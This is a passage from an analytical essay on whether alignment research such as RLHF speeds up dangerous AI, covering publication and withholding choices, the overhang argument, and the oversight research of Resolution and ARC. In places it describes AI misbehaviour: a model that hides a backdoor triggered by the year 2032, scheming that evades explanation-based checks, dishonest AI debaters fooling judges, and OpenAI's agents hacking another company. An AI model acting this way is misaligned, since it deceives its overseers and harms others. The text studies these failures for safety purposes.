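Ngo answers this last claim with a result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more of them usually make it more capable.) This seems to show that RLHF was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size. But Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, objected that OpenAI had trained the small model to please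 those same raters, so it had probably learned their particular tastes. Ngo first replied that this didn't change his point much, but later conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

Another weakness of the comparison is that it counts against Christiano only if the larger model had already had supervised training. Otherwise it shows that RLHF is better than no fine-tuning at all, which nobody disputes. Ngo adds a note in brackets saying that the larger model had been trained this way, but the sentence he quotes refers to it simply as GPT-3.

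A fairer comparison is between two models that OpenAI sold in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. However, the two models may have been trained on different data. Both also benefited from human ratings, so the comparison may understate what those ratings contributed.

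Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and argued with Christiano in the comments on his post, thought RLHF had turned an unviable product into a viable one. He pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which alarmed users in early 2023. Habryka believed Microsoft had trained it with the best alternative to RLHF, though his evidence was another writer's guess about Microsoft's methods. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, provides better evidence for this side. Speaking about Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind trained with RLHF, he said that the raw networks weren't very compelling to talk to and that a real chatbot needed RLHF. He also said he hadn't expected the method to work, because it seemed too easy. His doubt makes it harder to believe that every company was about to use RLHF, although several groups published related ways of training models to follow instructions around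 the same time as InstructGPT.

Christiano and others replied that most of ChatGPT's success came from its design. It was free and easy to use, whereas earlier models mainly reached software developers, and the public hadn't noticed how good they were. This is plausible, but a free chatbot might not have reached 100 million users if it had insulted them. The evidence suggests that RLHF helped make chatbots usable. It is much less useful for estimating how long companies would have taken to do this without RLHF, which the test requires.

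#### How much time it cost

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Christiano at first thought this was far too much to credit to one product, since many other decisions had also affected investment. A later comment in the exchange pointed out that the variances, rather than the individual effects, have to add up to the total. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

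Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that and guessed that the increase would bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought that the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at general-purpose AI than most investment was, and so sped up its development three to five times as much.

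The table applies Anna's and Ben's values for a lost month to these estimates. The last row uses a figure from a reader of Ngo's history, who guessed that the whole AI safety community had brought AI forward by at most 24 to 48 months.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Cost to Anna (points) | Cost to Ben (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, on his own work from 2017 to 2020 | A few days (taken as 3) | 0.02 | 0.003 |
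| Christiano, on the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.05–0.18 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Habryka's multiplier applied to Christiano's 1–2 weeks | 3–10 weeks | 0.14–0.46 | 0.02–0.08 |
| A reader of Ngo, on the whole safety community | At most 24–48 months | 4.8–9.6 | 0.8–1.6 |

The largest figure is almost 500 times the smallest in the same column, mostly because the rows cover one researcher, one product and a whole movement. The size of the group affects the argument that someone else would have done the work. Suppose three teams would each invent a useful method within a week of the others. Each team accelerates AI by only a week. But if all three held back, the method might arrive a year later, in which case they jointly accelerate AI by a year. Conjecture made a similar objection to Christiano, arguing that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher reasoned as he did.

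Something like this may have happened in 2022. As Ngo points out, the people most likely to have built a chatbot if OpenAI hadn't were researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic who also said they were motivated by alignment. Another reader objected that Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on, only more slowly and with less focus. A single researcher can reasonably use the small discounted figure, but a foundation that funds much of the field should count the combined effect of everyone it supports.

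#### What it gained

None of this shows that RLHF failed the test, because the test also depends on how much the work helped safety. Christiano argued that researchers learn more about alignment failures by building a system than by speculating about it, and that more ambitious methods use the same ingredients as RLHF. When a critic said his work must have been neutral if others would have done it anyway, Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. That is a fair point, but it applies to the harm the work did as much as to the benefit.

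Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, told Ngo that he would rethink his career if past alignment work had made things worse overall. Marks didn't think Ngo had shown this. He said that today's models could do much more damage but mostly don't, and that they write out reasoning people can monitor. He attributed much of this to building AI from language models. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but thought most of it was luck.

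Ngo doesn't claim to know whether the acceleration was bad for the world, since he thinks nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He mainly argues that the researchers deceived themselves, and that "alignment research" therefore no longer reliably describes work that makes AI safer. After readers told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised an early follow-up paper on RLHF for measuring how the method breaks down when pushed too hard, Ngo said he had moved a little from thinking the work had gone wrong predictably towards seeing it as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

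Ngo also withdrew an accusation against Amodei, whose team at OpenAI had written a paper showing that language models improve predictably as they grow. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even this paper, inferring this from Amodei's position as head of the team and senior author. Other people then told Ngo that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and that a well-placed source had said Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo's history is weaker evidence about that decision because he knew so little about it when he first described it.

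### The overhang argument

People who defend faster progress often say that delay creates an overhang. This is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could later produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

A reader who defended this argument against Ngo stated it more carefully. Faster progress now means the world reaches every level of capability sooner, including the dangerous ones. But it will have fewer chips at that point than if it got there later, so it will pass through the dangerous levels more slowly. That could be worthwhile if researchers and governments learn most from systems that are close to dangerous, as Christiano also believes.

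An invented example shows what the trade involves. Suppose that:

- the world's computing power doubles every two years, whatever anyone does;
- AI will spend 12 months in a critical stage, between the first alarming systems and the first lethal ones;
- it passes through that stage at a speed proportional to the computing power available when the stage begins.

If safety research makes the critical stage begin six months sooner, the world will have 16 per cent less computing power at that point, and the stage will last about 14.3 months. Humanity gains 2.3 months in the critical stage but loses six months before it, so lethal AI arrives 3.7 months sooner. The earlier start helps only if a month in the critical stage is worth more than about 2.6 months before it. If a month before the stage is worth 0.2 points, a month in it would have to be worth at least 0.53.

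The overhang argument assumes that the research doesn't affect how fast computing power grows. If the research also produces a popular product, and investors respond by paying for more chips, the world may have as much computing power at the earlier date as it would otherwise have had six months later. The critical stage would then still last 12 months but start six months sooner. Ngo thinks this is close to what happened, and cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. One of his readers countered that chip manufacturers are already working at capacity, so more money can't produce chips any sooner. If that is right, the overhang argument is stronger in the short run, but it weakens once the extra money has paid for new factories.

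Ngo also says people apply the argument too freely. They choose the part of AI progress they want to speed up and assume something else will hold the rest back. One group works on better methods, another on investment and another on public awareness, each relying on a bottleneck that somebody else is removing. He calls this the "bottleneck of the gaps".

AI systems that improve their own software could make matters worse, because progress might then become very fast without any new chips. Ngo argues that if this happens soon, all the work that people justified as using up spare hardware will have hastened it. The argument's defender replied that self-improvement would still be slower with fewer chips. Another reader thought early acceleration was badly timed, because it makes self-improvement more likely to begin just when spending on hardware is rising fastest. On that view, an early start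 no longer means that there is little computing power in reserve.

Conjecture raised a more basic difficulty, which is that using up an overhang and discovering a new capability are often the same thing. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, only a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew that this improved the answers. Once the technique was widely known, companies trained their models to use it, and capabilities rose significantly. Conjecture takes this as evidence that ignorance had usefully slowed AI down. Ignorance did have that effect, but the rapid rise afterwards is also what we would expect if the overhang argument is right.

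So the overhang argument can succeed only if its defenders name the resource that is piling up, show that their own work won't make it pile up faster, and explain why later months are worth so much more than earlier ones. Even Marks, who defends much of the research that Ngo attacks, thought the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

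The gain in survival is also hard to estimate, partly because research teams often measure their success with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Suppose a new model answers 75 per cent of the questions in a safety benchmark truthfully, up from 60 per cent for the previous model. If nearly every more capable model does better on the same questions, the improvement may have come from general progress that would have happened without any safety research.

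*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study, examined how common this is by comparing models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. One of its authors wrote in a comment on Ngo's history that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated highly with general capabilities. These included benchmarks of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what RLHF trains it to do. The study recommended that researchers report this correlation instead of relying on verbal arguments that their work is relevant to safety.

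A high correlation mainly affects the left-hand side of the test, because it makes a better score weak evidence of a gain that wouldn't have happened anyway. It doesn't show that working on the benchmark speeds up AI, since a team might find a method that makes models more truthful without making them more capable. A low correlation doesn't prove that the work is harmless either, since a team might train a large new model just to study a behaviour unrelated to capability, and the company might then sell it.

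The figure of one half is also becoming outdated, because companies have changed how they train models since 2024. Another reader asked the study's author for results on models from 2025 and 2026, but nobody in the discussion supplied any. The method is cheap, so a funder needn't wait for published results. The funder can ask a grantee to run its safety benchmark on a dozen existing models and check whether their ranking matches their ranking on general ability. If it does, the grantee should show an improvement between models of similar ability before claiming progress on safety.

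### Signs of motivated reasoning

A board that runs the test will usually have to rely on estimates from people who want to do the research. Conjecture argued that such people should need an overwhelming case before they deliberately advance capabilities, because the incentives all favour doing so. Capability research brings money, prestige and publications, so people will find arguments for it more quickly than arguments against it.

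It also pointed out that one group can go ahead without anyone else's agreement. Suppose ten groups independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it helpful. There is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. So a group that finds itself alone in thinking a project is safe should take the others' reluctance as evidence that it is wrong.

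Another warning sign is that the reasons for a project change while the project stays the same. Some researchers at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer path to advanced AI than reinforcement learning. In Ngo's account, alignment researchers at all three leading companies later scaled up language models and then applied reinforcement learning to them. He takes this as significant evidence that the original argument was insincere. It's weaker evidence than he suggests, because someone could reasonably fear agents trained entirely by reinforcement learning and still see less danger in using it to adjust a language model. But a board should expect people who change their method this way to explain why their earlier worry no longer applies.

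People's actions may also contradict their arguments. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help relieve a computing overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make any overhang larger, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, but either way the chip plans removed the safety argument for rushing.

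The omissions in a defence are also worth checking. Ngo complains that Christiano's account of RLHF's effects originally didn't mention ChatGPT, though Christiano published it about two months after the launch. The account also didn't discuss the InstructGPT comparison, even to explain why the result might be misleading. If a team's estimate of how much it has sped up AI omits its most successful product, the board should ask for a new estimate, preferably from someone with no financial stake in the answer.

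None of these signs proves that a project is harmful, and people can honestly disagree about whether it is. One of Ngo's readers thought he overused motivated reasoning as an explanation, since people who expect AI to do most of the alignment research will naturally worry less about advancing capabilities. Critics have incentives too. Another reader told Ngo that his contrarian views had won him plenty of status, and that this might be influencing him as well. Ngo admits that money and prestige were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

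Ngo distrusts calculations like the one in this test, because anyone can adjust a guess about what would have happened otherwise until it gives the answer they want. He would treat an appeal to such guesses as rationalisation unless the person making it had shown a lot of integrity. The defender of the overhang argument agreed that such reasoning is hard and often biased, but saw no great alternative. Written estimates at least give a sceptical board member something definite to challenge. If a programme passes only on the assumption that nine tenths of its acceleration would have happened anyway, the board can ask who would have caused it, by when, and whether they would also have produced the safety benefit.

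## Choosing whether to publish, withhold or stop research

An organisation doesn't have to stop a research programme that fails the acceleration test. Most of the harm comes from other people using the results, and the organisation can partly control who sees them and when.

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Duplicated work and uncorrected mistakes | Anyone can use the result to build more capable AI | Companies build products on the method and ignore the safety part |
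| Delay | Some acceleration, if the result would have sped up later progress | Safety researchers have to wait too | Somebody else publishes first |
| Share privately | Use by AI developers, until somebody leaks it | Fewer critics, and resentment among those left out | The idea turns up in a product |
| Withhold | The same, with less risk of a leak | Outside criticism, recruits and credit | Often it doesn't, because no outsider can see the mistakes |
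| Redirect | Acceleration from the old topic | Expertise, and perhaps the most promising line of work | Companies find a use for the new topic as well |
| Stop | All acceleration by the organisation | All of its safety benefit | Dangerous AI arrives at much the same time, with fewer safety methods |

Suppose Anna's institute has a result that would add 0.06 points to the chance of survival because other safety researchers would build on it. If everybody knew the result, it would also bring dangerous AI two weeks closer, which by Anna's figures would lower the chance of survival by 0.092 points. Publishing would therefore lower it by 0.032 points overall.

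If Anna shows the result only to researchers she trusts, she might keep 0.04 points of the benefit, with a 30 per cent chance of a leak that has the same effect as publishing. Sharing privately is then worth 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.032, or about 0.018 points. Keeping the result inside the institute might preserve only 0.01 points of the benefit, with a 5 per cent chance of a leak, so that is worth about 0.008 points. Stopping is worth nothing, so Anna should share privately unless she thinks the chance of a leak from doing so is above about 45 per cent.

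The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know the result. If each of 20 people has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, there is a 33 per cent chance of a leak in the first year and a 70 per cent chance within three years. With five people, the chance in the first year is about 10 per cent. The institute also can't do much about researchers who take a job at a frontier company and remember what they learned, because it can't threaten them with prison as a secret military project could.

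Delaying publication achieves less than it seems to. A one-off improvement in capabilities brings dangerous AI closer by the same amount whenever it becomes public, as long as that happens before dangerous AI arrives. Holding it back for six months gains nothing unless safety researchers use those months well. Delay helps more when publishing a result would speed up all later progress. If publication would make the whole field 4 per cent faster, a six-month delay puts dangerous AI off by about a week. OpenAI's paper on how predictably language models improve with size, which the company held back for about six months, may have been such a result. Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that the paper did a lot to convince academics that AI with general, human-like abilities was plausible.

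Redirecting research is the natural choice when a whole topic is risky. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of the research group Convergence Analysis, quoted in the online essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, give this advice about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Their simplest suggestion is to work on a safer topic. They say researchers who stay in interpretability can pick safer parts of it, or proceed carefully and choose whom to tell. Sam Marks of Anthropic thinks avoiding questions because they are "just" about capabilities makes for bad science, since anyone who studies alignment keeps running into such questions.

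### MIRI's undisclosed research

The longest test of withholding began in 2018, when MIRI decided to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was already cautious. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that it had "tried paranoidly" to make sure one earlier result wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although the work was a moderate amount of mathematics with no practical engineering.

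MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) described the new research only in general terms. Modern AI developers train models by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each improve the model's score. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI, one that people could understand and align from the start. It wrote much of its software in the programming language Haskell. MIRI was excited about its progress, and nobody there expected the research to end soon.

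MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that research had "continued apace". But in *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Nate Soares, who was then running the institute, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong.

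Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right either, because they haven't seen the research. Another team with the same idea might therefore spend years repeating the failure. Despite the secrecy, MIRI's leaders recognised within about four years that the approach wasn't working, but outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner.

The benefits of secrecy are harder to identify. Since the project failed, there may have been little for AI developers to use, and MIRI itself had said that its new algorithms wouldn't be sorting cat pictures any time soon. Its leaders also worried about spreading the way Soares and Yudkowsky thought. According to an insider quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, they believed that this way of thinking was useful for both alignment and capabilities, and that if they discussed their work with other alignment researchers, it might spread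 to OpenAI and speed up progress there. The insider concluded that MIRI hadn't had enough evidence for this theory and "should have shared more".

The policy allowed exceptions. In 2020 MIRI's researchers and associates published mathematical work on agency and on reasoning under uncertainty, and Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so donors could not reliably judge the institute by its publications. It didn't run short of money, though. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year, towards spending of slightly more than $7.4 million.

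### No credit for steps not taken

Individual researchers have also kept ideas quiet. Ngo praises a researcher known as Janus, who he says knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason in writing) more than a year before it became mainstream. As he understands it, she didn't publicise it widely because she worried about accelerating AI.

One commenter on *What just happened?* had pushed hard for EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, to do the same. The commenter now doubts that the effort made any difference, and isn't sure it would be worth repeating. Several people knew the trick, and a secret like this lasts only until someone who sees no reason to keep it discovers it too. The people who stayed silent may have gained some time, but they couldn't control how much.

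Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), a research group in Prague, withheld ideas because it thought they were easy ways to make AI more capable. Jan Kulveit recalled that at its first retreat, in early 2023, the group discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to work through a problem, as people do with pen and paper, and how to build software around a model to help it carry out long tasks. The group wrote nothing about either idea and worked instead on the theory of agents made up of other agents.

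ACS then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote. ACS has had more funding since 2026 and is now growing, so the damage wasn't permanent. The benefit of not pursuing the ideas is doubtful, because when ideas are easy to find, somebody else can find them too.

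If groups that hold back dangerous ideas shrink while groups that publish them grow, funders and students will eventually find mostly the second kind. One researcher replied to Kulveit that they could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but would rather not die. Kulveit accepted that some people can keep this up, but he expects most to gradually adjust their beliefs until the better-paid work seems harmless. Ngo is more hopeful, and thinks small communities that give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they lose people who want money and status.

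It's hard to give that credit fairly, because anyone can claim to have held back a good idea. One reader of Ngo's post suggested publishing a hash of each withheld idea. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which reveals nothing about the text but lets anyone who sees it later check that it matches. Once others had discovered an idea, researchers could reveal their own text and prove they had written it down first. Another reader had considered this and given up, because showing that an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A funder could use a simpler version by keeping dated, confidential notes from its grantees and counting them as work when it decides whether to renew a grant.

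However, funders shouldn't assume that researchers always withhold work for safety reasons. Marks says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work reveals details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some of it also makes the models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race.

### The argument against individual withdrawal

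*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that this kind of restraint usually does more harm than good. The essay distinguishes "individual withdrawal", in which worried people leave AI work or keep their research to themselves, from slowdowns that governments enforce or companies agree on. A government can stop everyone, but individual withdrawal stops only people who are worried, so it can never produce a pause and at best makes AI arrive slightly later.

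However, the essay predicts that secrecy will make alignment research worse. Researchers who can't speak freely learn less from each other, and the people building the most powerful systems never see the work that might make those systems safe. Researchers who drop every idea with implications for capabilities may also drop the ones that would have worked, because learning how to build an aligned general intelligence involves learning a good deal about how to build a general intelligence.

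Withdrawal could also weaken the case for government action. Politicians take warnings about AI more seriously when they come from leading AI researchers. If everyone who is worried leaves the field, the experts who remain will tell governments that there is nothing to worry about.

Part of this argument rests on the optimistic premise that people who take the risk very seriously will probably build the first superintelligence with "utmost caution". A pessimist has little reason to accept this, especially after a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company. But the argument about research quality applies even if the companies are reckless, as long as they would use a safety method that somebody gave them.

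A long reply to the essay accepted most of these costs but defended withholding case by case. Suppose a researcher has an idea that, if true, every developer will have to discover on the way to advanced AI. The researcher can think about it privately until somebody else publishes it, then discuss the safety questions openly. This works well if those questions are quick to answer. If they need five years of shared work and the idea becomes public two years before dangerous AI arrives, the researcher has waited too long. The reply's writer makes such choices regularly and finds them stressful because they never learn whether they chose correctly.

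The essay's author answered that people should stop worrying about speeding up AI and ask only how to reduce the risk. The author argued that people fear making things worse more than they value making them better, so they believe in vague harms and dismiss equally vague benefits. That may be true, but it's a reason to estimate the harms more carefully rather than ignore them. A month of lost time matters because it affects the chance of survival. Anna counts it in the same points as everything else, so she has a single goal.

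### Stopping safety research altogether

A more extreme proposal, which appeared online in 2024, was to stop AI safety research. It made three claims:

- Safety researchers are still solving easy problems.
- Companies get the solutions for free.
- The solutions speed up capabilities.

Fixing the failures that people can see also leaves the ones they can't understand or predict, by which time the systems are more powerful.

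Critics of the proposal said that people usually solve hard problems by solving easier ones first. Engineers had to learn to control simple machines before they could land rockets on barges. This is a good reason to expect safety research to make some progress, but the research also has to produce a working method before AI capabilities become dangerous. Supporters of the proposal could fairly ask how, specifically, today's work would lead to such a method, and few researchers have explained this.

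Another objection is that withholding research could slow safety work more than it slows capabilities. If more than ten people work on improving AI for every one who works on safety, then even if all the safety researchers switched to capabilities, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10 per cent. But if stopping publication halved their productivity, safety research would slow by 50 per cent.

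These percentages measure different things, so a board has to convert them before comparing them. If dangerous AI is ten years away, making progress 10 per cent faster brings it about 11 months closer, which lowers Anna's estimate of the chance of survival by 2.2 percentage points. Suppose she also thinks that safety research as a whole raises that chance by 3 points. If its side effects speed up AI by only 1 per cent, they lower the chance by about 0.24 points, so both stopping the research and keeping it secret would be a mistake.

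The calculation assumes that a safety researcher affects capabilities no more than anyone else. Ngo thinks this is badly wrong, and that people who took alignment seriously have advanced capabilities far more than equally clever people elsewhere, often without meaning to. If he is right and the side effects speed up AI by the full 10 per cent, Anna would still be wrong to stop, because she would save 2.2 points and lose 3. Working in secret would save the same 2.2 points (if nothing leaked) and lose only 1.5. On these invented figures, she would need to expect much larger side effects to justify stopping than to justify secrecy.

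A reader of *What just happened?* raised a more practical difficulty. Suppose everyone who worried about extinction had gained some time by keeping away from influential AI work 15 years ago. If they were all afraid of discovering anything important, they would have had to use that time to solve alignment on paper, without learning much about how the systems think.

Some critics would redirect alignment research towards problems that appear only in much more powerful systems, rather than stop it. Those problems are harder, and companies gain less in the short run from solving them. They are also difficult to identify before the systems exist. The case for stopping such work, or theoretical work, is much weaker than the case for stopping work that mainly makes today's products more reliable.

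### A climb to Armageddon

There is also an argument that safety measures are harmful even if they don't speed AI up. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first. A fall from higher up could kill her, so a friend should refuse to give her the chalk.

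The three philosophers, two of whom also worked on the four survival stories, apply this to AI with four premises:

1. **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** if we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
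4. **Common Decency:** we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to all safety work, since sterilising a surgeon's instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later.

Suppose a safety measure would delay an AI failure but raise its death toll from 20,000 to 20 million. If those are the only two possible outcomes, the measure would result in 19.98 million more deaths.

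But the early failure may not be the last. Let r be the chance that it frightens people into giving up dangerous AI for good. If they don't give it up, the later failure happens anyway. Let q be the chance that the safety measure prevents the later failure permanently. The expected deaths are:

- without the measure: 20,000 + (1 − r) × 20 million
- with the measure: (1 − q) × 20 million

The measure saves lives on average if q + 0.001 is greater than r. Certain Failure means that q is zero. But if r is also zero, the measure still saves the 20,000 people who would have died in the early failure, and the later disaster is the same either way. So the argument depends on Getting Worse, which assumes that the first failure settles how bad things will get. That is true of a climber whose fall ends her climb, but AI companies may carry on after an accident.

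Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this objection with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village, and you obviously should, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. They present this as a challenge to Comparison, although in the example Comparison remains true and Getting Worse becomes false. They reply that real cases are less certain, because the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They add that AI which seems safe may attract money and bring the final disaster closer, but concede that the overall effect is complicated.

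They have more to say against people who hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Safety has to be almost perfect, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Even if powerful AI is also used for protection, a temporary lapse could cause a disaster, which would be worse the later it came. These are good reasons to think q is small, but they don't show that it's smaller than r, which may also be tiny.

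The other reply they consider is mitigation, or limiting the damage when a failure happens, like a net below the climber. They think it faces the same obstacles, and that some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone. Mitigation may also make the timing of failures less predictable, and the extra harm when failures come late could outweigh the harm avoided when they come early. But they don't object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, and they accept that handles fixed to the rock could be worth having, because the climber could grab them as she fell, even though they would also let her get higher.

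A board can compare q and r for particular projects. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an early accident would end dangerous AI development. A method with a 10 per cent chance of keeping superintelligence under control would pass easily, but a patch that hides small failures in today's models and would have no effect on a stronger system would fail. The board could still fund the patch if the developers agreed to publish every failure it caught, because a well-documented near miss might, without killing anyone, persuade some of the people an accident would have persuaded.

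## Continuing technical research because the outlook is poor

Pessimists who expect technical research to come too late, but keep doing it, have to explain why it will matter. Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano have each given an answer. Irving expects superintelligence within a few years, and in 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on theory he thinks the companies neglect. Christiano has returned to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where a very small staff is working on the organisation's fallback.

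Neither Resolution nor Christiano is as pessimistic as Nate Soares. Resolution's launch announcement has the heading "Alignment is not on track", but the text below it says only that it is unclear whether alignment is on track. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He puts the overall probability of an AI takeover at a similar level, well below the 50 per cent he gives if development is unrestrained. A board that thinks catastrophe is probable therefore can't simply adopt their conclusions.

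### Resolution's bet on theory

Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before he co-founded Resolution, which launched as Sequent. Resolution has since received $160 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

Irving mainly worries about what happens when AI passes human ability. Until then, people can usually tell good work from bad and reward the good. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. An AI that surpasses its human judges could similarly learn tricks that fool them. He also recalled that DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racism when it answered factual questions, but readily wrote racist poems once the team had trained it to write poetry. Irving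 accepts that more capable models may carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably, but thinks companies are relying on this too much.

One of Resolution's research areas is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help supervise AI that people can't judge unaided. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may know less than either, picks the winner. Training rewards winning, in the hope that true answers are easier to defend. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested debate with human debaters and physics problems. Dishonest debaters could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong. Irving thinks this could defeat any form of scalable oversight, and says nobody has a good solution.

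Resolution's researchers want to build a simplified mathematical model of such a situation, with AI systems that are much stronger than the judge but not all-knowing, and find out which training methods work in it. Ideally they would prove that, with enough training time and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution isn't attempting one for neural networks. It would prove results under simpler assumptions, then try to bring companies' methods as close to those assumptions as possible.

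This is also meant to make automation easier. AI systems can propose many theorems and try to prove them, and researchers can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Experiments on small models provide a second way to reject bad ideas.

If its research succeeds, Resolution could use a proof and a small experiment to show a company that one training method fails in a particular way and another doesn't. The company would still have to make the better method work on its own models. Irving thinks safe methods may be two to ten times slower, which is hard to accept in a race but might be acceptable during a pause. Resolution would also count finding serious obstacles as a success, because they would be evidence for slowing down. Irving thinks the slowdown should already have started.

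Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch, so on his forecast it would reach full size at about the time its work had to be finished. The plan therefore depends on AI doing much of the research, or on superintelligence taking longer than he expects. He says it could take ten years and hopes it does.

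### ARC's fallback

Companies mostly judge a model by testing it, which can't reveal behaviour that never occurs during the tests. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Even without such a trigger, a model that did something catastrophic once in a billion conversations would have about a 99.9 per cent chance of passing a million tests.

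ARC wants to calculate the chance of such behaviour from the model's internal workings. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, describes the planned method in roughly four steps:

1. Watch the model during training and identify the structure that training adds to it.
2. Use that structure to improve a program that predicts the model's behaviour from its parameters.
3. Estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic in use.
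4. Train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

The program in step 2 must not assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. For example, suppose you want to know what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors, and 60 of the 100 you check at random do. An ordinary survey would estimate 60 per cent. ARC's kind of estimate starts from a mathematical reason to expect half and treats each number checked as evidence only about itself, so the 100 checks hardly move it from 50 per cent. Likewise, a thousand harmless answers from an AI model would not count as evidence that the next one is harmless.

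An estimate like this can be badly wrong if it leaves out a pattern. ARC's researchers believe that whenever this happens, some explanation of the pattern would correct the estimate. Christiano thinks such explanations very likely exist for neural networks. He gives less than even odds to his second bet, that finding them by computer won't be much harder than training the network was.

ARC has made progress, but far less than its plan needs. *Competing with sampling* (2025) described a narrower goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. ARC can now do this, on average, for a simple type of network with random parameters. Useful models have trained parameters, however, and the *Mike's-Eye View* says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use their structure. ARC has also spent little time on real-world data or on what the finished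 system should be aligned to. In Hilton's earlier experiments on very small language models, methods that used the model's internals beat simple sampling but lost to sophisticated methods that didn't use them.

The explanations might also miss the most dangerous behaviour. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) might contribute nothing to a model's performance, so a method that explains performance could leave it out. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the group now had much clearer answers to most of the essay's questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

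Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. When he also counts smaller benefits, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of takeover from 20 to 19.6 per cent.

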